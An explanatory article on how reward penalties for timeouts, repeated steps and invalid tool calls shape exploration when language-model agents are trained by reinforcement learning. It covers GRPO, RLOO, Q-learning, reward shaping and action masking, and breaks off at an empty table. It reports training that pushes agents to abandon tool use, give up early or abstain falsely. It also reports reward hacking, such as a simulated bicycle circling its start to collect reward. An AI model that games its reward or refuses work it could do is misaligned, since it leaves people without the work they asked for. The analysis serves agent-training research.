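# Penalties for timeouts, repeated useless steps and invalid actions in training AI agents, and their effect on exploration

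## What is penalised, and how a penalty reaches the agent

An AI agent here means a language model that works on a task by calling tools. The model writes a command, and software outside the model runs it and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes the next command. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and an automatic check gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Many attempts contain wasted steps. Some calls never return, some change nothing, and some contain errors that stop any tool from running. Developers often subtract a little reward for each wasted step to save time and computing power, but this penalty also changes which actions the agent tries later, and therefore what it can learn.

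### Five failures in one attempt

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints. The task is to find out whether order 4417 arrived late and, if so, to refund the shipping fee. The agent can search the company's policy documents, query a database and issue refunds. One attempt might run like this:

1. The agent writes a call to open the order but leaves out a closing bracket. The parser cannot read the call, and no tool runs.
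2. The agent sends a correctly written refund request. The refund tool rejects it because the case file contains no delivery date yet.
3. The agent searches the policies for "late delivery" and gets three documents. It runs the same search again and gets the same three.
4. The agent looks for the delivery date with a database query that compares every order with every other order. After 60 seconds the software stops the query.
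5. The agent tries variants of the query until it reaches its limit of 30 steps. The attempt ends without a refund.

The call with the missing bracket is malformed, meaning that the parser cannot read it and so no tool runs. How many calls count as malformed depends on the parser. *T²PO* (2026), a training method for agents that act over many turns, uses two parsers. The strict one requires a reasoning segment and an action segment in a fixed format. If the output fails this check, a relaxed parser tries to extract the action from the first action field, but the output still counts as badly formatted.

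The rejected refund is a refused action, meaning a well-formed call whose preconditions do not hold. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, makes a similar distinction between calls with a wrong tool name or malformed parameters and calls that need the output of a step the agent has not yet taken. A parser alone can catch a malformed call, but checking whether a precondition holds requires the environment, which is everything outside the model that responds to its actions.

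The repeated search is a no-op step because it leaves the environment unchanged and gives the agent no new information. The original search also changed nothing, but it wasn't a no-op because it returned three documents. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) detects no-op steps by comparing each new observation (the text that the environment returns) with every earlier one in the same attempt. Exact comparison works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, because the feedback there comes from fixed templates. It would miss repeats in an environment that words the same fact differently each time, and it can flag a sensible step, such as checking twice whether a long job has finished. A refused action can also be a no-op step. The agent learns from the first refusal that the refund needs a delivery date, but it learns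 nothing new from an identical second refusal.

The stalled database query is a call timeout, in which the software stops a tool call that has run too long. By then the server may have begun or even completed the action, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes. If the refund request had stalled instead of the query, the customer might already have the money, and a retry might pay the refund twice.

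The end at step 30 is an episode cut-off, which stops the whole attempt at a limit on time, steps or context length (the amount of text the model can take in). Some training systems and benchmarks record the causes of cut-offs separately. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) assigns every attempt one reason for ending, with different entries for an unreadable tool call, repeated identical actions, an exhausted budget and a server error. For training, the main distinction is between the agent's own failures and failures of the system around it. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an infinite loop in the agent's code as the agent's failure, but not a crash caused by another attempt using up the memory on the same machine.

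### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

The policy, here the language model itself, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent's situation is the full history of earlier commands and their results, and the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first step to success, failure or cut-off. In the paper's basic scheme, the reward is 1 if the agent's final change to the program passes the tests and 0 if it does not, and the steps in between receive no reward. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes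 other designs that also reward progress along the way.

Training repeats a cycle. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that better behaviour becomes more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the direction of the adjustment, the policy gradient. With the history written as $h_t$, it is

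$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward this policy earns. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. The symbol $\tau$ stands for a rollout, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over rollouts the policy produces. The sum runs over the steps $t$ of a rollout, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action after the history $h_t$.

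The remaining term, $A_t$, is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout or action did than a baseline. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A penalty acts only through $A_t$. The trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward, which lowers the advantage and so shifts the probabilities. The agent need not receive any message about the penalty.

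The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the choice of baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) runs several rollouts of the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which can greatly magnify a small penalty. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not divide. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, explains that each rollout also contributes to the baseline for the others, so the method needs no second network to estimate the policy's expected reward.

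Both methods usually give one advantage to the whole rollout. If the complaints agent had eventually issued the refund, the update would have made the malformed call more likely along with every other step. In a failed rollout, sensible steps become less likely along with the bad ones. A penalty on the rollout's total reward likewise affects every step. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to predict future reward and computes an advantage for each token, so a penalty can fall more directly on the step that incurred it. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead diagnoses its own errors after each rollout, and the trainer divides a limited penalty among the steps where it can verify an error. For tasks that end in plain success or failure, *My FAULT* caps the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure, so that steps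 from a flawed success still score higher than steps from a failure.

### Five treatments

The most direct penalty is to subtract reward, which can be done in several ways. *T²PO* deducts a fixed amount for output that fails the strict format check. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) deducts heavily for timeouts and repetition loops, and moderately for flaws such as a missing final answer. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls beyond an allowance; a task that needs four calls, for example, allows six without a deduction. In one of its coding environments, *Maco-RL* (2026) still checks the work of an agent that exceeds its budget, and gives the agent 80% of the reward it earned. Because the cut is a percentage, rollouts that earned no reward are not penalised.

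A designer can instead give a cut-off rollout zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues do this for agents that operate everyday applications. Zero still acts as a penalty if other rollouts of the same task succeeded, because it lies below the baseline and makes the advantage negative. When they moved to software repair, they changed the value to −0.2 for rollouts that ended with nothing to test, to separate these from rollouts that produced a wrong repair.

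Loss masking excludes all or part of a rollout from the training update, so that the update neither rewards nor punishes it. A masked rollout's reward can still count towards the baseline, which is the average reward of the group. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific code, masks cut-off rollouts but keeps their reward in the average. *Maco-RL* removes rollouts that suffered an infrastructure failure from both the update and the average. Take four rollouts of one task: a success with reward 1, two failures with 0, and a server crash that the system records as 0. With the crash included, the average is 0.25 and the success is 0.75 above it, which makes the success look better than it was. Without the crash, the average is 0.33 and the success is 0.67 above it. Masking can also apply to single turns. Before reinforcement learning begins, Golubev and colleagues train their model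 to imitate its own successful rollouts, masking the turns that caused formatting errors.

Some failures can be prevented before they happen. Under action masking, the software sets the probability of invalid actions to practically zero. Constrained output applies the same idea to text by allowing, at each token, only continuations that keep the call well formed. This prevents missing brackets, but it prevents refused actions only where the environment can list the permitted actions in advance, which is possible in a board game but not in most company databases. Masking can't remove every slow query, because a query usually has to run before anyone can tell that it is slow.

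The remaining option is to return an error message and base the reward only on the final outcome. The message is added to the history, so the agent can correct itself at the next step. A failed action then matters only through the steps it uses up and any effect it has on the outcome. This leaves the agent free to try actions that might fail, but it gives no direct signal against a bad habit that rarely spoils the outcome.

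Many systems combine treatments. For example, when *T²PO*'s relaxed parser can find an action in a badly formatted output, the system runs the action but still deducts the penalty.

### What exploration means

Exploration here means which actions the agent tries and which states it reaches. A state is a situation of the environment, such as a room with its cupboards open or shut. For each rollout, Dupty and colleagues count how many distinct observations appear, how many places the agent visits, and how many of its information-gathering actions return something new. They also record whether the agent ever sees the object it needs. In addition, they count distinct states over all of training, because an agent can search widely within each rollout and still follow the same route every time.

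The randomness of a policy is different from the variety of states the agent reaches. Its usual measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible actions at one step. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. An agent that chooses at random among ten wordings of a search has high policy entropy, but if all ten return the same three documents, it keeps reaching the same state. An agent that always opens the next cupboard in a row has zero policy entropy but reaches a new state at every step. State entropy, which applies the same formula to the share of steps spent in each state, is low for the first agent and high for the second.

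Randomness still matters during training, since a policy that never varies cannot discover that another action earns more reward. But a rise in entropy does not show that an agent has explored more. Designers can encourage exploration directly by adding an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching new states or observations. Dupty and colleagues penalise repeated observations instead because, they argue, a strong reward for novelty could draw the agent into varied but irrelevant behaviour.

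### How to recognise caution and brittleness

An overly cautious policy avoids penalties by not attempting useful actions. Task success alone cannot reveal this, because success also falls when an agent tries and fails. Detecting it also requires measuring the share of tasks attempted and the tool-call rate, which is the average number of calls per task. Suppose an agent is given 100 solvable tasks. Before a penalty is introduced, it attempts 95 and solves 57. Afterwards, it attempts 60 and solves 48. Its success rate per attempt rises from 60% to 80%, but it solves nine fewer tasks. If an agent makes fewer tool calls and still solves as many tasks, it has become more efficient rather than overly cautious.

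The tool-call rate also detects agents that start a task but give up too soon. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should decline to act, lists false abstention and treating one "not found" result as final among its failure patterns. However, Golubev and colleagues point out that agents in real use must know when to abstain, and that rewarding only success pushes a coding agent to submit a repair even when it is unlikely to work. A test for excessive caution therefore needs tasks the agent is known to be able to solve, or at least tasks with a known solution.

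A brittle policy does well under its training conditions and fails when tasks, limits or safeguards change. Testing for brittleness means changing one of these conditions. Dupty and colleagues change the tasks, testing their household agent in scenes absent from training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) changes the limit. It trains a model on mathematics problems with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per answer, then tests both the trained and untrained models with caps of up to 64,000. Tests on new tasks also need a comparison with the untrained model, because a poor score might otherwise mean only that the new tasks are harder. Safeguards can be tested by switching off the action mask or output constraint and counting the invalid actions the agent then takes.

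## Why a small penalty can widen or narrow exploration

The best-known argument that a penalty can improve exploration predates language-model agents by decades. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has to find a goal and knows nothing about its surroundings. Earlier work had concluded that the number of steps such an agent needs could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change in the reward or in the agent's starting estimates prevents this exponential growth. The 1996 journal version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes the change in reward as "penalizing the agent for action executions". The proof relies on a property of Q-learning, the algorithm they studied, that the usual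 methods for training language models lack.

### A cost of 1 per step in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The number estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The agent chooses the action with the highest number, receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and updates the entry:

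$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons start every entry at zero and give a reward of −1 for each action. They set $\alpha$ to 1 because each action always has the same effect. The new entry is −1 plus $\gamma$ times the best value in the next state.

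An agent starts in room 1 of a five-room corridor, and the goal is in room 5. The agent can move left or right, except in room 1, where it can only move right. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and suppose the agent happens to go left whenever two moves look equally good.

| Step | Room | Move | New value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | left | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | right | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | right | −1 |
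| 5 | 3 | left | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | right | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | right | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | left | −2 |
| 9 | 3 | right | −1 |
| 10 | 4 | right | −1 (goal) |

At step 2 the agent moves left from room 2 and lands in room 1, where the only move is worth −1, so the value of moving left drops to −2. When the agent returns to room 2, moving right still has its initial value of 0 and looks better. The same thing happens in rooms 3 and 4. The agent makes each wrong move once and reaches the goal in ten steps. Zero is an optimistic estimate here because every action is penalized, so the agent favors actions it has not yet tried.

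Now suppose the agent gets no penalty for steps and a reward of 1 at the goal. Every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches room 5, so all choices are tied and it moves at random. In this corridor, reaching room 5 takes 16 steps on average. The gap between this agent and the penalized one is much larger if each wrong move sends the agent back to room 1. The move out of room 1 is forced, so a random agent then needs three correct choices in a row, which takes 22 steps on average. With 21 rooms it needs nineteen in a row, which takes about 1.6 million steps on average.

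*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports that, with the penalty, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to $|A||S|^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. For 21 rooms and two actions, that product is 882. The paper repeats the comparison on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95, and learning was again faster with the penalty. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, was about 0.0024 with a reward at the goal and 0.0485 with a penalty per step. The penalty therefore made the gap about twenty times larger, so the best action was easier to tell from the next best.

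The penalised agent still wastes steps because it stores values but no map, so it can walk back and forth through rooms it has already visited. Koenig and Simmons describe a variant that tries new actions in the same order but uses a map to take the shortest known route to each. In one family of state spaces, the variant's step count grows at most with the square of the number of states, while plain Q-learning's can grow with the cube.

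Their result also assumes that only the goal ends a run. If the corridor had a "stop" action with the same penalty of 1 as every other action, the agent would maximise its reward by stopping at once, because even the best route from room 1 has a total penalty of 4. Language-model agents nearly always have such an action, since they can submit an answer or declare the task impossible at any time.

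### How starting values change the effect

The penalty broadened exploration only because the starting values were high relative to the cost. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derive this condition in *Reward function and initial values*. If every step earns the same reward $r$ and the agent never reaches the goal, each action's value tends towards $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is −10 for a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

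The same penalty per step can widen or narrow exploration, depending on the agent's initial value estimates. If the estimates start at 0, each update lowers the estimate for the action just taken, so untried actions look better. If they start at −10, the first update changes nothing and the agent behaves at random. If they start at −20, the first update raises the estimate, so the agent prefers what it has already done. Matignon and colleagues call this "moving round in circles".

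The test used a maze of 20 by 20 squares, with a reward at the goal and no cost per step, which puts the dividing line at zero. Agents with starting values above zero found the goal faster in the first trials than agents that started at zero, but after some trials they were slower because they were still exploring other squares. The results include no curve for starting values below zero because those agents took too long to reach the goal.

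### What changes in policy-gradient training

A language model trained by policy gradient chooses actions using probabilities that come from its earlier training, rather than a table of values. An unlikely action stays unlikely until something raises its probability. Penalizing a familiar action raises the probabilities of the others, but by very uneven amounts.

The arithmetic is simple for a policy that gives each action a score and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and receives an advantage of −1. One update with step size $\eta$ lowers the score of $a$ by $\eta(1-\pi(a))$ and raises the score of every other action $b$ by $\eta\,\pi(b)$. An alternative therefore gains in proportion to the probability it already had. With a step size of 1 and a penalty on repeating a search, the probabilities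 might change like this:

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Answer at once | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Open another document | 0.04 | 0.047 |
| Query the database | 0.01 | 0.011 |

About 93% of the lost probability goes to answering immediately. A Q-learner with optimistic starting values would instead have chosen an action it had never tried. In a real language model, all actions share the same parameters, so an update for one action can also affect the others in ways this calculation leaves out.

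Moving probability to familiar alternatives can still be useful. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems using only their wrong answers, making each of those answers less likely. Performance improved, and the models kept producing varied solutions. The paper's gradient analysis gives the same explanation as the softmax example, with probability moving from the wrong answer to alternatives that were already likely under the model. This works well if those alternatives include good ones. For an agent penalised for a tool call, however, one of the most likely alternatives is often to make no call.

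The effect of a penalty also depends on the baseline. Q-learning compares an action the agent has tried with actions it has not tried, whereas GRPO and RLOO compare rollouts only with one another. If four failed rollouts each take 30 steps with a penalty of 0.01 per step, each ends with −0.3 and every advantage is zero, so the penalty that drove the Q-learner into new rooms has no effect. If one of the four instead gives up after five steps, it ends with −0.05, the highest in the group, so training makes giving up more likely.

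### The break-even rule

Whether a penalty discourages an attempt depends on the odds. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a success earns $V$, and the agent expects to incur $k$ penalties of size $c$ along the way. The attempt is worth $pV - kc$ on average. An agent that does nothing earns 0 and pays no penalties, so the attempt pays only if

$$pV > kc, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{kc}{V}$$

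With a reward of 1 for success and five expected penalties of 0.01, an attempt has a positive expected return if the agent succeeds more than 5% of the time. Raising the penalty to 0.1 raises that threshold to 50%. Every task with worse than even odds then has a negative expected return, even though a designer may think of 0.1 as small next to a reward of 1.

Both $p$ and $k$ change during training. An untrained agent rarely succeeds and makes many mistakes, so the rule discourages attempts most when the agent most needs practice. Suppose an agent starts with a 2% chance of success and averages five penalties of 0.01 per attempt, so that each attempt is worth −0.03 on average. With practice it might reach a 60% chance of success and one penalty per attempt, which would make each attempt worth 0.59. The update depends only on the current value of −0.03, so it makes attempts less frequent and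 gives the agent fewer chances to learn.

An agent can sometimes earn reward by guessing without using a tool. If a guess succeeds with probability $p_0$ and incurs no penalty, the condition becomes $(p-p_0)V > kc$. Guesses can be right quite often on multiple-choice questions, so a tool has to improve accuracy over guessing by enough to outweigh the penalty for using it.

### How group methods change the size of a penalty

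Under the break-even rule, a penalty of 0.01 counts a tenth as much as a penalty of 0.1. RLOO preserves that ratio, but GRPO often does not, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table lists the advantages for groups of four rollouts, in the same order as the rewards.

| Rewards | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.033, +0.033, +0.033, −0.1 |
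| 0, 0, 0, −0.01 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.0033, +0.0033, +0.0033, −0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +1.72, −0.50, −0.50, −0.72 | +1.03, −0.30, −0.30, −0.43 |
| 1, 0, 0, −0.01 | +1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.59 | +1.00, −0.33, −0.33, −0.34 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.033, +0.033, +0.033, −0.1 |

For the top row, the mean reward is −0.025. Three rollouts lie 0.025 above it and one lies 0.075 below it. Dividing these distances by the standard deviation, 0.0433, gives +0.58 and −1.73. A penalty ten times smaller makes both the distances and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the results are the same.

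If the group contains one success, that success accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the penalty again matters little. With a penalty of 0.1, the penalised failure is 0.22 below the other failures, compared with 2.31 in the group where everyone failed.

*TAP* (2026), a method for training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, shows that in general a single rule-breaking rollout in a group of $G$ receives an advantage of at worst $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the penalty. If $k$ rollouts receive the same penalty and all rewards in the group are otherwise equal, each penalised rollout gets $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the others gets $\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. So if three of four failed rollouts are penalised, the fourth gets +1.73, the same as if it alone had solved the task. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which for groups of four multiplies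 every advantage by 0.87 and turns −1.73 into −1.5.

When no rollout solves a task, the penalty supplies the entire training signal. All four rewards would otherwise be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The penalty trains the agent to act more like the rollouts that avoided it. If those rollouts tried several sensible approaches while the penalised one repeated a single search twenty times, the update favours broader exploration. But if they answered immediately without calling a tool, the update reinforces that behaviour instead.

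A batch of 100 hard tasks shows how far GRPO can depart from the break-even rule. The agent makes four rollouts per task. Three guess at once and earn 0, and one uses tools. The tool-using rollout succeeds without a penalty on five tasks and fails with one penalty on the other 95. With a penalty of 0.01, tool use is worthwhile, since it earns 5 in total and loses 0.95 to penalties. RLOO encourages it, as the advantages of the tool-using rollouts add up to +4.05. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each penalised failure has one of −1.73, so the total is about −156. Raising the penalty to 0.1 turns the RLOO total negative, at −4.5, as the rule predicts, but leaves the GRPO total unchanged. In this set-up, GRPO encourages tool use only if it succeeds more than half the time, no matter how small the penalty.

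Two papers from July 2026 trace the problem to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, which is 0.75 for groups of four. The division is the only other difference between GRPO's advantages and RLOO's. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested the effect of the division on agents that need many steps and rarely succeed. The small extra term was a reward for prediction rather than a penalty, but the division affects both in the same way. Training collapsed with the division, while the extra reward was harmless under Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. Skipping the groups in which every rollout failed repaired only part of the damage.

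Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies accidental penalties. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier as the variance of rewards within a task shrinks, and a group of failures separated only by a small penalty has very little variance. If a busy server makes one rollout time out, that rollout may receive an advantage of −1.73 for something its actions did not cause.

RLOO avoids magnifying small differences in reward. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses RLOO to train research agents over as many as 75 rounds of tool calls, illustrates this with pairs of rollouts. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 give advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while a gap of 0.02 gives +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. But RLOO doesn't change the direction of the signal, so when no rollout solves a task, the unpenalised ones still get positive advantages,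 and thousands of small updates in the same direction can add up.

### When tools lose to direct answers

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) includes a proposition that restates the break-even rule in terms of group training. Its agent answers questions about live video. It can respond from the four most recent frames, zoom in on them, retrieve earlier scenes or wait for more video. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\eta_{\text{wrong}}$. Using a tool also subtracts $\lambda_{\text{cost}}C$, where $C$ depends on how much extra visual material the tool gives the model to process and $\lambda_{\text{cost}}$ is a weight.

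If a tool leads to a correct answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is $(1+\eta_{\text{wrong}})p - \eta_{\text{wrong}} - \lambda_{\text{cost}}C$. The same formula without the cost applies to a direct answer, which is correct with probability $p_{\text{guess}}$. Subtracting one from the other shows that every tool has a lower expected reward than a direct answer if even the most accurate tool satisfies

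$$p - p_{\text{guess}} < \frac{\lambda_{\text{cost}}\,C_{\min}}{1+\eta_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest tool. After subtraction of the group mean, rollouts with tools have a negative advantage on average and direct answers a positive one. If $\pi_0$ is the share of direct answers and $\Delta$ the difference in expected reward, the average advantage of using a tool is $-\pi_0\Delta$. With a difference of 0.01, it is −0.005 when half the rollouts answer directly and −0.009 when 90% do. The pressure against tools therefore grows as the agent abandons them.

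The proposition assumes that all calls have valid syntax, answers are either right or wrong, direct answers carry no tool penalty, and the agent gets no separate reward for useful evidence. It also assumes that the trainer subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. As the batch of 100 tasks showed, dividing can train the agent away from tools even where their gain in accuracy easily outweighs the penalty.

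At the paper's settings the threshold is low. The cost weight is 0.03 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5, so the right-hand side equals 0.02 times the cost of the lowest-cost tool. Costs run from 0 to 1, so a tool that improves accuracy by more than two percentage points always raises the expected reward, even after its cost is subtracted. In practice the proposition applies mainly where the agent can already guess well. Li and colleagues say this is common because coarse frames are often enough to answer a multiple-choice question. They therefore changed the training tasks so that only 28% of the task groups kept a clean view, and the rest had lower resolution, missing history or a question asked too early. They also added a reward for evidence that made the correct answer more likely. Their comparison kept the cost in place with and without this reward, so it measures the effect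 of the reward, not of the cost. Several trained search agents provide more direct evidence of tool avoidance.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers can add rewards and penalties without changing which policy is best, provided the additions have a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the condition. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

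$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is the potential and there is no discounting. If the potential at the end of a run is zero, the terms cancel in pairs and the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every run from the same start receives the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees this for every possible task.

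In the five-room corridor with its cost of 1 per step, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which rises from −4 in room 1 to 0 in room 5. A move to the right then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move to the left earns −1 − 1 = −2. Moving right now earns a higher immediate reward from the first step, and the best policy is unchanged.

Suppose the designer instead adds a reward of 3 for every move to the right and no extra penalty for moves to the left. The agent then gains 2 for a step right and loses 1 for a step left, so it can pace between two rooms forever and gain 1 per round trip. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to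 50 metres.

A flat penalty fails the condition for the opposite reason. Without discounting, shaping rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). A no-op step is the shortest loop, since it ends in the state where it began. Its potential-based reward is $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$, so a penalty of 0.1 violates the condition.

A language-model agent never returns to the same state, because each error message lengthens its history. The designer could therefore define the potential as −0.1 times the number of errors so far, and each new error would lower the reward by exactly 0.1. But the potential has to be zero at the end of the run, so the last step would add back every penalty. In GRPO or RLOO with one advantage per rollout, this scheme would have no effect, because it would add the same total to every rollout of a task. A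 flat penalty does affect those methods because it is never added back, which is also why it can change which policy is best.

A weaker safeguard applies when the best policy never incurs the penalty. That policy keeps its full reward while the reward of every other policy stays the same or falls, so it remains the best. Penalties for malformed calls often meet this condition, since a perfect agent would make none. Penalties for refused actions and timeouts meet it less often. For example, an agent may have to risk a timeout to solve the task if it can't know in advance which query will be slow.

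Even so, an unchanged optimum is little evidence that training will reach it. For a small grid world, Sowerby and colleagues generated about ten million random reward functions and found roughly 5,000 that made the same target policy optimal. Q-learning adopted that policy much faster with some of these functions than with others. Potential-based shaping has the same limit. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping a Q-learner has the same effect as adding the potential to its starting values. A badly chosen potential is therefore equivalent to pessimistic starting values, which may make an agent take exponentially long to find the goal even once.

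Under policy-gradient training, the agent can also stop collecting the experience it needs to learn. If an unskilled agent's attempts lose 0.03 on average, it makes fewer attempts after each update. Eventually, hardly any rollouts contain an attempt, so the agent rarely encounters the successes that would show what a skilled attempt is worth. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), a small avoidable penalty reduced success to zero in a hidden-path maze, although the best policy had not changed.

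## Invalid orders in a strategy game

In a strategy game, most of the orders an untrained agent can give break the rules. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) is an early controlled comparison of two ways to handle such orders, reward penalties and action masking. Its agents were small neural networks that learned the game from scratch.

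### The harvesting task

μRTS is a minimal real-time strategy game on a square grid. Each player has a base and a worker near some resources. The agent commands one player's units, and the other player's units stand still. The agent earns a reward of 1 when a worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

An order has eight parts: the square of the unit that should act, the type of action (do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack) and six parameters, such as a direction or a square to attack. By the paper's count, this gives about 2.4 million possible orders on a 4-by-4 map and about 3.1 billion on a 24-by-24 map.

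Most random orders fail at the first part, because the square they pick doesn't contain one of the agent's units. The agent usually has only two units, the base and the worker, so the probability of picking a square with one of them is 2/16 on the smallest map and 2/576 on the largest. The worker starts near the resources on every map, so harvesting itself stays much the same on larger maps while the number of invalid orders grows.

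Huang and Ontañón used four map sizes and trained every agent with PPO for 500,000 steps. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds. Agents without a mask received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for an invalid order. Masked agents received no penalty. Their mask covered only the choice of which unit acts and which target it attacks, so they could still give some invalid orders, such as telling a worker to harvest from an empty square.

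### What a mask does to the gradient

The paper explains masking with a policy that has four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. If the scores that go into the softmax function, called logits, are all 1, each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent samples $a_0$ and earns a reward of 1. The policy gradient for the four logits is

$$(0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25)$$

Now suppose $a_2$ is invalid. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the same action and reward now give the gradient

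$$(0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33)$$

The update raises the logit of $a_0$, lowers those of the other two valid actions and leaves the logit of $a_2$ alone.

With a penalty instead of a mask, the agent has to try $a_2$ before it can learn anything about that action. If it tries $a_2$ and gets a reward of −1, the gradient is (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25), which makes $a_2$ less likely. An agent with four actions can soon try all the invalid ones, but an agent choosing among 576 squares has far more to try.

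The second gradient is the exact policy gradient of the network and mask combined, even though the mask comes from outside the network. Policy-gradient methods require the acting policy's probabilities to be differentiable in the network's parameters. The combination meets this requirement because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The proof does not cover the network acting without its mask.

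Huang and Ontañón also tested the common mistake of sampling from the masked probabilities but calculating the gradient from the unmasked ones. These agents still earned between 38.5 and 59.6 per game, but their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for agents with the correct gradient.

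### Returns with penalties and with a mask

The table gives the average return per game at the end of training, excluding penalties. The last column gives the masked agents' return after Huang and Ontañón removed the mask.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
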